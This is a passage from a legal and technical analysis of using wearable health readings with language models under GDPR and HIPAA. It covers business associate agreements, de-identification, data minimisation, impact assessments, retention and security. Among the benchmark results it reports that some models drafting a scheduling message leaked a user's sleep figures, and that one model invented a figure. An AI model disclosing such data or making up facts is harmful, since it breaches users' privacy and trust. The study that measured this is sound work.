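Parliament may struggle to agree. Its two lead negotiators had more than 1,500 amendments to work through in October. Ströbele Romero reports that one of them, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, rejects compromises on data protection. The other, Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will not produce leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Either negotiator might change the AI clause, but the wristband company cannot wait to find out if it wants to train its model in early 2027. The current Articles 6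 and 9 will almost certainly still apply then, so it should ask its German wearers for explicit consent.

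## When HIPAA permits training or querying a model with patient readings

The wristband company holds the readings of 5,000 patients as a business associate of the hospital that gave them their bands. Section 164.506 of the Privacy Rule lets the hospital use those readings without the patients' authorisation for treatment, payment and its own health care operations, which section 164.501 defines, and the company may do so on the hospital's behalf. Whether this permission covers training or querying a language model depends on what the model is for and whom it will serve.

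### Three uses of the same readings

Suppose a hospital cardiologist sees that a patient's pulse rose above 130 on three nights and asks a model what could explain it. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, as in force in August 2026, defines treatment as providing, coordinating or managing health care. The cardiologist's question counts as treatment, so she does not need the patient's permission. Payment covers billing and reviews of medical necessity, so the hospital could also have a model draft a letter telling an insurer why the patient needs monitoring.

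In plan (a), patients ask questions through the question-answering feature. If the hospital offers the feature as part of its monitoring programme, answering them probably counts as treatment or, failing that, as care coordination, which falls under operations. But if the company's agreement with the hospital covers only collecting readings and showing them to nurses, the company is not allowed to add the feature on its own initiative.

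Suppose the hospital asks the company to fine-tune a model that warns its nurses when a patient at home is getting worse. This fits HIPAA's definition of health care operations, which includes quality improvement, evaluating outcomes, developing protocols and population-based work to improve health. But if the project's main purpose is to obtain "generalizable knowledge", it is research, which has its own conditions.

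Whether developing AI counts as research under HIPAA depends on what the project is designed to achieve. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) called this question one of "paramount importance." A model must work on patients it was not trained on to be useful, but that alone does not make its development research. A hospital that wants better alerts for its own nurses is not mainly trying to add to medical knowledge. Its purpose may change, for instance if the results are good enough to publish. In commentary that Bricker Graydon reproduces, HHS advises covered entities to document such a change.

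Finally, the company may want to use the same readings to improve the sleep coach it sells to the public. This use is the hardest to justify, because HIPAA defines health care operations as activities "of the covered entity", and the covered entity here is the hospital, which does not sell the sleep coach.

The hospital can sometimes share PHI for another organisation's operations. HHS originally required patients' authorisation for this, but heard that the requirement was obstructing payment, quality checks and fraud monitoring, according to its commentary in Bricker Graydon. It relaxed the rule in 2002, but only for recipients that are covered entities and have or had a relationship with the patient. The wristband company is not a covered entity, so the hospital cannot use this exception to share PHI with it.

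### What the business associate agreement must allow

Section 164.504(e) sets out what a business associate agreement must contain. It must:

- state how the business associate may use and disclose PHI, and forbid any other use unless the law requires it;
- require safeguards, and reports of breaches and unauthorised uses;
- hold subcontractors, such as a model provider, to the same restrictions;
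- help patients exercise their rights to see and correct their records and to learn who received them;
- give HHS access to the business associate's relevant records;
- require the business associate to return or destroy the PHI at the end, if feasible;
- let the covered entity end the contract after a serious violation.

Under the text in GPO (2018), the agreement may not authorise the company to do anything that would violate the Privacy Rule if the hospital did the same. There are two exceptions, for the business associate's own "proper management and administration" and for data aggregation, which means combining several covered entities' PHI to analyse their operations.

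The company must also stay within the contract, even where the rule would allow more. J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces both requirements from section 164.502(a)(3). If the agreement does not mention training, the company may not tune even the hospital's own model, although the hospital could lawfully ask it to. A clause allowing the company to use PHI "to improve its products" does not make it lawful to train the retail sleep coach, because the hospital could not use PHI for that purpose without authorisation either.

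Companies usually avoid this problem by de-identifying the readings, because HIPAA does not restrict training on data that meet one of its two de-identification tests. HIPAA allows the creation of such data as a health care operation. But HHS treats removing the identifiers as a use of PHI, so the company may do it only if the agreement gives permission. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* advise the parties to specify whether the business associate may de-identify PHI, how it will do so and what it may do with the result.

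Real agreements are not always so specific. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* has no clause on de-identification, but it lets OpenAI process PHI "as otherwise permitted by applicable law". OpenAI could argue that this wording allows it to de-identify PHI. A hospital that wants to prevent that should ask for an express prohibition.

### Is improving a vendor's product part of the hospital's operations?

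Vendors have some support for arguing that such training counts as part of a hospital's operations. When HHS wrote the Privacy Rule, it said that operations include business functions "necessary for the covered entity to remain a viable business", as quoted in Holland & Hart's *Use of PHI for Non-Patient Purposes*. Hospitals depend on their vendors' software. If the wristband company uses the 5,000 patients' readings to improve its detection of irregular heartbeats, the hospital's future patients benefit, even if the company's retail customers do too.

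HHS's later guidance, which the same law firm quotes, weakens that argument. It limits operations to the activities listed in the definition and describes them as those a covered entity needs to run its business and support treatment and payment. Under this guidance, it is not enough that the hospital also benefits from a better retail product.

A vendor could rely instead on the exception for its own management and administration, one of two that Holland & Hart say let a business associate use PHI for its own purposes. The exception covers only what is "necessary" for "proper management and administration", which describes accounting or legal advice more naturally than product development. A vendor could argue that improving products is part of running a technology company, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) wrote that the rules on data mining by business associates were "not always clear".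 But if the exception covered product development, a vendor could use PHI for almost anything that helped its business. FBT Gibbons' *Business Associate Liability Under HIPAA* likewise treats the exception as a narrow departure from the rule that vendors receive PHI to help the covered entity, not for independent purposes.

Data aggregation lets vendors do slightly more with patient readings. If a second hospital joined the programme, the company could pool both hospitals' readings to compare how their patients recover from surgery, provided both agreements allowed it. It could arguably also train one model for both hospitals. However, the analyses must relate to the hospitals' operations, and Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) warns that HIPAA defines "data aggregation" more narrowly than the large-scale pooling of health data that the term suggests.

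HHS does not appear to have ruled on when HIPAA permits training or querying a model with patient readings. PogoWasRight's *AI in Health Care* reports that HHS's proposed Security Rule would confirm that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in a regulated organisation's AI training data. That would settle how the data must be protected, but it would leave open who may train on them. The November 2026 Privacy Rule probably does not answer this either, since none of the main changes that Pennic lists concerns training. When HHS consulted the health sector on AI, the sector asked for a coordinated strategy, support with governance and help in evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

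Lawyers who advise hospitals are cautious about training models with protected health information (PHI). *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article on AI in health care, says only that training a vendor's commercial model "will not necessarily fall" within treatment, payment or operations. Morgan Lewis (2026) say that organisations cannot rely on PHI to train a general-purpose model, even if they first used the PHI for one of those purposes. They say that training with PHI requires a proprietary closed-loop system, appropriate permissions and adequate procedures for destroying the data.

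The cautious view fits the text better. The company should therefore tune a separate copy of the model for the hospital and keep that copy, and the readings used to tune it, out of its retail product. Its engineers could still apply general lessons, such as which model size works best, but the company could not use the tuned parameters to advise its 35,000 retail customers.

Under HIPAA, the hospital can train its own model without asking patients, but the vendor needs their authorisation or another permitted route to use their readings for its general product. Under the GDPR, a wearable maker would usually need explicit consent for both uses.

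### Authorisation, research and limited data sets

The company can train its general product on a patient's identifiable readings if the patient signs an authorisation. Section 164.508 (GovInfo, 2021) requires the authorisation to be in plain language and to name the information, who may disclose it, who may receive it, the purpose, and an expiry date or event. It must also tell the patient about the right to revoke it and warn that the recipient may pass the information on without HIPAA's protection. "Your pulse, movement and sleep readings from the monitoring programme, to train the company's commercial sleep coach" would be specific enough, whereas "Your data, for innovation" would be too vague.

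The hospital generally may not refuse to treat someone who does not sign an authorisation, although a research project may require one from participants who receive treatment. Patients can revoke their authorisation in writing at any time, but this does not undo what the company has already done in reliance on it. If a patient revokes after training has finished, HIPAA probably does not require the company to retrain the model, though it must stop using that patient's readings for new training.

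*From Algorithm to Exam Room* calls authorisation "hit-or-miss". As with consent in Germany, the patients who sign may not be typical.

Research can go ahead without authorisation if an institutional review board or a privacy board approves a waiver under section 164.512(i). The board must find that:

1. the use poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, with plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against reuse;
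2. the researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver;
3. they could not practicably do it without the PHI.

A commercial sponsor can meet these conditions if the project is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. For a study of 5,000 current patients, the second finding may be the hardest to obtain, because all of them use the company's app and the company could ask for their authorization there. A waiver would be easier to justify for old records from patients who have moved or died. The third finding would also be in doubt if de-identified readings were enough for the study.

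A hospital can use a limited data set without the patient's signature or a board's waiver. Under section 164.514(e), the hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses, email addresses, account numbers and device serial numbers, but can keep dates, cities and postcodes. Keeping dates is useful for sensor data because a model that predicts recovery needs them to distinguish a raised pulse two days after surgery from one two months after.

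The result is still PHI, and the hospital may disclose it only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that sets out the permitted uses, limits who may receive the data, requires safeguards and forbids attempts to identify or contact the patients. A university could use the data to study heart rhythm after surgery. The wristband company could not use it for ordinary product development, which is a commercial purpose rather than research even when direct identifiers have been removed.

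### When the hospital gets something in return

Payment can make an otherwise permitted disclosure unlawful. Section 164.502(a)(5)(ii) prohibits a covered entity or business associate from selling PHI without an authorisation stating that the disclosure involves payment. A sale is any disclosure for which the organisation receives something of value, directly or indirectly, from or on behalf of the recipient.

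A sale need not involve a cash payment. Offering the hospital a 30% discount on wristbands in exchange for the right to train the company's retail model on patients' readings would very likely be a sale. The hospital may pay the company for work done on the hospital's behalf, because the company, as the business associate, is then receiving money rather than paying it.

For research, the hospital may charge a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data. If a limited data set cost $8,000 to prepare, the hospital could charge that amount, but it would need patients' authorisations to charge $80,000. De-identified data are not PHI, so the hospital could sell them without authorisation.

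### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

A hospital or vendor that wants to use a commercial model must also accept the provider's terms. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* and Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* show that each company's agreement covers only some of its products. OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* have similar provisions on training.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
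|---|---|---|
| Main products under the agreement | API with modified retention, ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians, Enterprise with a regulated workspace | HIPAA-ready API, Claude in Microsoft Foundry, HIPAA-ready Claude Enterprise |
| Products outside it | Consumer ChatGPT, ChatGPT Business | Free, Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
| Provider's own training on API content | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |
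| Fine-tuning for the customer | Included | Not on the list of covered features |

Plan (a) would send prompts through the provider's API. OpenAI normally keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers that send PHI must instead use one of two settings, which OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) calls "Modified Retention". Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not save the content to disk when the customer uses eligible features. Under modified abuse monitoring, it leaves the content out of its abuse logs, but some features still store it. One of the main ways to query a model stores answers for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. OpenAI reserves the right to require retention for particular models after giving the customer written notice.

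Anthropic does not keep conversations by default, according to its *API and data retention*, but it keeps them for 30 days with its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Its *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists the HIPAA-ready API under "standard retention", which Anthropic elsewhere equates with 30 days. The wristband company should therefore plan for 30 days whichever model it chooses. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the content for up to two years, even under a BAA.

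The lists of covered features also affect how the company builds plan (a). If the model writes code to analyse the readings, as Google's health agent does, the company would have to run that code on its own servers, because Anthropic does not allow its hosted code execution on the HIPAA-ready API. OpenAI's guide forbids customers from creating OpenAI accounts for patients, so patients would have to ask their questions through the company's own app.

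OpenAI's November 2024 addendum also requires customers to ensure that only trained and licensed people use the model's output in health care activities. The company might breach that clause if a hospital patient received an answer about her heart rhythm with no clinician involved. It should check whether the current agreement still contains the clause and, if so, ask the hospital to have a nurse review such answers.

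For the hospital's own model, OpenAI is an easier choice than Anthropic because its agreement covers fine-tuning. OpenAI keeps the training data until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow fine-tuning solely for the customer's use, but the customer should not send PHI to a fine-tuning service unless Anthropic confirms in writing that its agreement covers that service.

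Both providers let eligible customers accept a standard agreement online, and Anthropic does not allow changes to its version. A hospital that wants its own clause on de-identification would need to negotiate a custom agreement. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises that contracts define data ownership, use rights, retention and limits on reuse. OpenAI warns customers that signing its agreement does not make their application HIPAA compliant. It promises not to train on customers' data by default, but they must still ensure that their own use of the readings is lawful.

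If the hospital withdraws its permission, OpenAI's guide requires the company to delete all content containing the hospital's PHI, including conversations and uploaded files. The guide does not say whether the company must also delete a model it has already tuned on those files.

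## Deciding how much data the model may receive

Even if a German wearer agrees to send "up to 30 days" of readings, the GDPR may still require the company to send less. HIPAA also limits the amount for the hospital's 5,000 patients, but with exceptions that the GDPR lacks. Under both laws, the limit depends on the purpose, so the company has to find out how much data a model needs to answer a question under plan (a) or to learn to give advice under plan (b).

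### The limits in each law

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the company must collect readings for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The readings must be adequate, relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. Because they must be adequate, using too little data can also be a breach, for example if a model judges a month of sleep from one night. The company may keep the readings in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.

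Article 25 of the GDPR requires a controller to build these limits into the product, both when designing it and while running it. The default settings must restrict how much data the controller collects, how it uses the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. An app that sent a wearer's whole history to the model by default would breach this rule.

The CJEU applied data minimisation strictly in Max Schrems's case against Meta in October 2024 (C-446/21). It held that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has gathered, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. Health advice is a better reason to use data than advertising, and plan (b) at least limits the data to two years. But it includes every type of reading without any assessment of which ones the model needs.

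HIPAA's counterpart is the minimum necessary standard in section 164.502(b). The text, as reproduced by J. J. Keller, requires a covered entity or business associate to make "reasonable efforts" to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum needed for the purpose. Section 164.514(d), in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lets the organisation write a standard protocol for routine disclosures, but for other disclosures it must set criteria and review each request individually. Plan (a) would send thousands of similar prompts, so a protocol listing the readings that each type of question may use would suit it.

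An organisation may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified doing so. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, it can give that justification once, in its written policies. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) concludes that pasting a whole patient record into a chatbot to draft a single letter probably exceeds the minimum necessary.

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard is looser than the GDPR's. HHS has said that it is "not an absolute standard", as quoted in the Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025), which also calls the rule ambiguous and poorly understood. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2016), a federal advisory body, asked HHS to update its guidance, but HHS's main guidance page still lists July 2013 as its last review date.

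### Treatment, patients and authorisation

HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists six exceptions to the HIPAA standard. The three that matter most for sensor data are disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment; disclosures to the patient; and uses the patient has authorised.

If the hospital's cardiologist asks the wristband company for a patient's full heart-rate trace, the treatment exception lets the company send all of it. It is less clear whether the cardiologist can then put the whole trace into a model, because the exception covers disclosures to a health care provider, and the company that provides the model is not one. Holland & Hart describe the exception more broadly, as covering disclosures for treatment, but still advise clinicians to enter only what the task reasonably needs. Following that advice is safer until HHS addresses the question.

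Under plan (a), the company makes two disclosures for each question. It sends readings to the model provider in a prompt, then shows the answer to the patient. The exception for patients covers the answer, so the app may show a patient every reading it has about her, but the exception doesn't cover the prompt.

An authorisation removes HIPAA's minimum necessary limit for whatever it covers. If a hospital patient signs one for two years of readings to train the retail sleep coach, HIPAA does not require the company to consider whether six months would be enough. Under the GDPR, consent does not remove the data minimisation requirement. If a German wearer agrees to the same two years, the company must still show that it needs that much data.

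### Sizing one prompt

Suppose a wearer asks "why am I tired?" and the company considers sending 30 days of data. If the band's pulse sensor takes 25 readings a second, the possible prompts differ enormously in size:

| Version | Values per day | Values in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pulse signal, 25 readings a second | 2,160,000 | 64,800,000 |
| Heart rate, one value a minute | 1,440 | 43,200 |
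| Six daily summary figures | 6 | 180 |

The six figures could be hours asleep, time awake during the night, bedtime, resting heart rate, steps and minutes of exercise. They are enough to show that she has slept an hour less than usual since Monday, or that her resting heart rate has risen. The raw signal would add almost nothing to the answer, because the band has already calculated her heart rate from it.

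Daily figures can hide a short event. If her pulse jumped above 130 on three nights while she lay still, her average could look normal. The company's own software could check for such jumps and send minute values for only those nights. Three nights of eight hours come to 1,440 values. With the daily figures, the prompt would contain 1,620 values, less than 4% of the full minute-by-minute series.

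She may not need 30 days of figures either. If she asks about this week, the company could calculate her usual level for each measure from the past month and send it with seven days of figures, for a total of 48 values.

The number of values in a prompt is only a rough guide to how much the prompt reveals. One line stating that the wearer probably has hypertension reveals more than a month of step counts does. A system that adds such predictions to the prompt, as Google's system did using SensorFM, can send fewer numbers but disclose more about the wearer's health to the model provider.

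### Summaries, series, encodings and code

Early experiments put raw motion readings into prompts. HARGPT, a system in Ferrara's 2024 survey, recognised people's activities this way better than traditional models did. But in one 2024 study cited in *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), language models did little better than chance at reasoning about numeric series. In another 2024 study cited there, an agent that wrote and ran code answered questions about wearable data far better than a model reading the numbers.

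A larger comparison from Meta supports the use of code. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WearableQA*, wrote 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 real people. Each record had up to 500 days of daily figures for 16 measures, and each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same data in several forms:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Correct answers |
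|---|---|
| Daily figures as rows of text | 51.2% |
| A text table with summary statistics added | 51.9% |
| A separate chart for each measure | 36.6% |
| Rows of text, plus the ability to run Python code | 71.3% |

Changing the text format made hardly any difference, and charts made the answers much worse. Running code added 20 percentage points with no extra data. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.4, so the gap may now be smaller. Lee and colleagues always started from daily figures, so their results do not show whether minute-by-minute values or raw signals would help.

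In one test, removing the older history from the prompts reduced the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 75.9% to 39.8% on questions that depended on that history, such as whether a reading was unusual for that person. Accuracy on questions about a recent period stayed at 58%. A company that always sends 500 days of data is therefore sending more than some questions need, but if it always sends only a week, the model will get other questions wrong.

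Kodathala and colleagues at the company Sports Vision AI tested minimisation directly with nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The researchers also built the system that did best. They generated 45 days of data for each of ten invented people and asked 100 questions under three kinds of data access. In the first, the model received the whole daily export. In the second, it could fetch any of the data. In the third, it sent its question to a "broker", software that calculated the answer with tested code and returned only a short result.

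With the whole export, the models answered 83% of questions correctly and typically received 11,630 characters of health data per question. With free access, they answered 82% correctly and typically received 666 characters, and with the broker, they answered 97% correctly and typically received 934. The broker's lead over the whole export shrinks from 14 points to about 7 after removing both the runs that hit a length limit and a question whose answer key matched the broker's own rule. The two strongest models scored at least 96% however they received the data, so they didn't need the whole export for these questions.

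The broker did worse on harder questions from an older public benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 65% correctly with the whole record and 45% through the broker, and Fable 5.2 fell from 67% to 52%. The team then changed how the broker chose what to release so that, for example, it could give a count when asked how many days met a condition. On new questions, six open-weight models then scored 55% both with the whole record and through the broker. When the team used the benchmark's own answer key, however, the models scored 47% with the whole record and 40% through the broker. The team did not repeat this test with the strongest models. Part of the original loss seems to have come from the broker's design, and the team recovered that part without releasing the whole record.

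*A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result for simple look-ups. An agent that fetched only the relevant data was right 98.3% of the time, against 97.9% for a model that received everything, and it used less than half as much text as that model. Nobody tested whether this small difference was statistically significant, but fetching less data did not reduce the measured accuracy.

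Another approach is a learned encoding, in which a separate program, called an encoder, compresses the sensor series into numbers that a language model can use directly in place of text. *MotionTeller* (2025) linked an encoder for movement data to an existing language model, and its summaries of people's behaviour were consistently better than those from ordinary prompts. *TRACE-TS* (2026) describes OpenTSLM, which does the same with medical time series and can answer questions about them.

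Encodings could keep detail that daily averages lose, but the encoder needs the detailed series as input. Commercial model services generally accept text, images and audio, not another program's internal numbers, so the wristband company would probably have to run its own language model to use them. For plan (a), the company would do better to calculate the figures in code on its own servers and send the model only the results.

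### Whether large sensor models need raw data at scale

Plan (b) also raises the question of how much data may be used for training. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that wearables need models trained on huge and varied collections of sensor data, as language models are trained on huge collections of text. If this is right, a company could argue that it needs every reading it can get.

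The evidence that scale improves performance is fairly strong. Narayanswamy and colleagues trained versions of SensorFM on data from 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and five million people, increasing the model's size along with the data. The largest version was the best on 33 of 35 health predictions, and performance had not levelled off. However, Cai and colleagues point out that earlier evidence of such gains came from uniform hardware worn in the same place on the body, so the gains may not carry over to a mixture of devices.

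The evidence for raw data is much weaker. SensorFM learned from one-minute figures, and Apple's model from hourly ones. Narayanswamy and colleagues acknowledge that minute figures lose the variation between heartbeats and very quick movements, which may matter for some medical tasks. According to Cai and colleagues, minute values preserve short events such as an irregular heart rhythm, hourly values suit states such as fatigue, and daily or weekly values show stable trends but blur anything brief. A developer therefore has a case for using detailed readings to detect a rhythm disorder, but mostly not to coach sleep.

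The benefits of scale also give the wristband company's argument only limited support. Google multiplied the number of people by ten at each step. If 14,000 of the 20,000 German wearers did not consent, the company would still have up to 46,000 people instead of 60,000, which is a much smaller change. Fine-tuning also usually takes far less data than training from scratch. The University of Chicago team tuned its sleep adviser on 1,200 people's records, with at most 60 days each.

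### When better accuracy makes data "necessary"

If minute-by-minute values make the sleep coach slightly more accurate, the company could argue that it needs them because a less accurate coach serves its purpose less well. The CJEU gave some support to this type of argument in *Huber* (2008), a case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals. The court accepted that a central register could be necessary if it allowed the authorities to apply the law more effectively.

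But almost any extra data might improve a model a little, so minimisation would mean very little if every gain justified using more data. Recital 39 of the GDPR sets a stricter test: a company should use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The experiments with Python and the broker show that better code is one of those means, so the company should try it before asking for more readings.

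The size of the gain matters too, as does whether it serves the product's stated purpose. If minute values raised the share of useful sleep tips from 90% to 91%, the company would struggle to justify collecting 240 times as many values as the six daily figures. If minute values raised the detection of dangerous heart rhythms from 60% to 85%, the company would have a good case, provided it had told wearers the product was meant to detect such rhythms. Better prediction of diabetes would not justify using minute values for a sleep coach.

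Article 5(2) requires the company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so it should run the comparison and keep the results. It can do this with a small group of consenting wearers, because testing on everyone's data would mean processing data that may prove unnecessary. HIPAA's reasonableness standard gives the hospital more discretion, and a documented improvement in alerts for its nurses would probably be enough to justify minute-by-minute values.

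### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 requires a controller to assess the risks in writing before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. It always requires an assessment for large-scale use of special category data, for large-scale monitoring of public places, and for systematic profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR gives no number for "large-scale", but health data from 20,000 people, collected day and night, almost certainly qualify. German regulators also require an assessment for smaller-scale processing if a company repeatedly collects health data through sensors or apps and processes them centrally. The wristband company therefore needs an assessment for both plans.

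The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. The company must consult its data protection officer and, where appropriate, ask wearers for their views. If the risk remains high despite the measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before starting the processing. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply and can take six more for a complex case.

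A short version for plan (b) might read as follows, if 6,000 German wearers had agreed to take part:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Processing | We will fine-tune a model on our own servers to give sleep advice to all wearers. We will use six daily figures per person for up to 730 days, about 26 million values, without names, email addresses or serial numbers. Our lawful ground is explicit consent. |
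| Necessity | We will start with 1,200 people and 60 days each. We will add people or days only if the advice improves by a margin we have fixed in advance. We will leave out minute values because the coach discusses nights and weeks. |
| Risks | The model could repeat part of someone's record. Staff could recognise a person from an unusual sleep pattern. The volunteers may be healthier than other wearers, so the advice could be wrong for people who are ill. |
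| Measures | We will test for repeated records before release, limit access to the training set, and delete it 90 days after release. Clinicians will check the advice for wearers with common illnesses. We will remove anyone who withdraws before the next training run. |
| Decision | We will not release the model until it passes both tests. We will consult the regulator if a high risk remains. We will review this assessment before adding a sensor or a new use. |

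A real assessment would be longer and would include the test results. The necessity entry reduces the amount of data the most. Under the original plan, the same 6,000 people would have contributed about 6.3 billion pulse values alone.

HIPAA has no equivalent assessment of whether a project needs the data. The hospital can still ask the company for one before allowing training on patients' readings.

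### Keeping the readings on the device

The company could send even less data by calculating the figures on the wearer's phone, as the coaching app *Bloom* does. An earlier coaching system made the model decide before every reply whether to look up health data, which caused many unnecessary queries and long delays. *Bloom* dropped that step, which reduced both queries and delays.

The language model could also run on the phone, but small models are much less capable. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, which are small enough for many phones, scored just under 20%, when guessing would score 10%. Both are older models, and neither had access to code. The more recent Gemma 4 26B scored 42.5% on the same test, but it needs a powerful computer. It scored 99% on the simpler questions in *AskWearables* when used with the broker, although a larger model on a remote server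 turned each question into a query.

As a middle course, the company could host an open model on its own servers. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* notes that this keeps data within the organisation's control, but that open models may perform less consistently and require more technical expertise. The company would also have to pay for the hardware. If it relied on a model on the wearer's phone instead, it would lose most of its ability to notice and correct bad answers, unless wearers chose to report them.

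Minimising data before sending them to an outside model also has small drawbacks. Kodathala and colleagues found that, with the broker, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 6.5 seconds to answer instead of 3 and cost slightly more per correct answer. Fable 5.2, however, cost less than half as much with the broker as without it, because it had far less text to process.

The broker also made models less likely to disclose too much. In one scenario, a user asked a scheduling assistant to write to their manager about moving a meeting, and some models included the user's sleep figures. Across four such scenarios, models given the whole export disclosed something they should not have in 55% of runs. With the broker, this happened once in 300 runs, and the model had made up the figure it disclosed. The three strongest models almost never disclosed too much under any design. But relying on them instead of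 the broker would still give the whole export to them and to the companies that run them.

### How long to keep them

For plan (a), the company needs a prompt only until the model has answered. It should therefore choose the shortest retention period the provider offers, even if this rules out some features and makes faults harder to investigate. Wearers may want to keep the answers, so the app could store each one until the wearer deletes it.

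Deciding how long to keep the readings themselves is harder, because wearers value their history and some questions depend on it. The company could keep minute values for 90 days and only the six daily figures after that. After two years, it would hold about 133,000 values per wearer instead of 1.05 million pulse values. However, it could no longer recalculate old sleep scores with a better algorithm, and a doctor could not look back at a particular night from last year. Wearers could choose to keep the minute values for longer.

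This schedule would also prevent the company from training on two years of minute-by-minute readings. Under the GDPR, it cannot keep detailed readings just because they might be useful for a model one day. If it has a definite plan and the wearers' consent, it can keep a separate training copy with its own deletion date. The separation would make it easier to show that the training set does not include readings kept to answer a wearer's questions.

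## Securing the readings and reporting a breach

The company has to protect every copy of the readings it keeps or sends. Article 32 of the GDPR covers the German wearers' readings and binds both the company and the model provider. HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic PHI, so it applies to the readings of the hospital's 5,000 patients. No equivalent federal rule covers the 35,000 retail customers' readings, though the FTC can act against careless security.

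### What the two laws require

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk". The company must consider the likelihood and severity of harm to wearers, the protection available and its cost. The article lists measures to use where appropriate: encryption and pseudonymisation, keeping systems confidential and reliable, restoring data promptly after a failure, and regular testing. Encryption is not always compulsory, but a company that stored 20,000 people's pulse and sleep records unencrypted would struggle to defend that choice. Fines for breaching Article 32 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

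The Security Rule is more detailed. An organisation must first analyse the risks to all the electronic PHI it holds. It must then adopt a list of measures, many of which the rule labels "required" or "addressable":

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Required |
| Regular review of system activity, such as access logs | Required |
| A separate login for each user | Required |
| Automatic logoff | Addressable |
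| Encryption of stored data | Addressable |
| Encryption of data in transit | Addressable |

If a measure is addressable, the company must assess whether it is reasonable for the company and, if so, adopt it. If not, the company must document why and use an equivalent alternative where one is reasonable. It could hardly argue that encrypting the connection to a model provider is unreasonable, since commercial services offer this as standard.

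The rule also requires audit controls, which record activity in systems that hold PHI. Ordr, a device-security vendor, notes that this standard has no detailed specifications. The company holding the PHI must therefore keep these records but can choose how.

### One reading from the band to the prompt log

A band may store pulse readings until it can connect to the wearer's phone by Bluetooth. Someone nearby could intercept an unprotected connection, so the band should encrypt it and pair only with a phone the wearer has approved. HIPAA probably does not apply yet, even if the wearer is a hospital patient, because the readings have not reached the company. For a German wearer, the GDPR's duty to build data protection into the product already covers this step.

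The app should keep the reading in encrypted storage on the phone. If it also copies the reading to the phone's shared health store, other apps the wearer has authorised can read it there. The company cannot control those apps, so it should let her turn off the copying.

The phone then sends the reading over an encrypted connection to the company's server, where the main safeguard is access control. A support agent, for example, needs to know whether the band is syncing but doesn't need to see the wearer's pulse. Each employee should have a separate login, and someone should review the access logs often enough to notice unusual activity, such as an engineer opening 400 patients' records on a Sunday. The company should also store names separately from readings and test its backups.

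HIPAA's integrity standard requires protection against improper changes to the data, including accidental ones. If a faulty update changed a heart rate reading from 134 to 34, the model could warn the wearer about a dangerously slow pulse.

When a user asks why she slept badly, the company sends her readings to the model provider. The company should identify the request with a random number instead of her name. It should also protect the access key for its provider account, because on some services anyone with that key could retrieve stored conversations.

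The last copy is in the prompt log, which engineers keep to investigate faults. The log is easy to overlook because nobody designed it as a health database, but it can contain the readings, the question and the model's answer. Each question can add another 30 days of data. A wearer who asks 20 questions in a month could put 864,000 pulse values in the log at one a minute, or 3,600 if the company sends only six values for each day. By default, the company should log only the time and any error code. If engineers need the full text, the company could give a few of them access for several days and then delete it.

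### Risks that language models add

Prompt logs have already leaked. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone, with no password required. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats.

A system can also show one user's data to another, as ChatGPT did on 20 March 2023, according to OpenAI's account. A fault in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. It may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix the fault.

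That leak came from a fault in ordinary software that stored recent data for quick reuse, not from the language model. The wristband company could make the same mistake, and a title such as "Pulse over 130 after heart surgery" would reveal a lot on its own. The company's server should check that each answer belongs to the logged-in account before displaying it.

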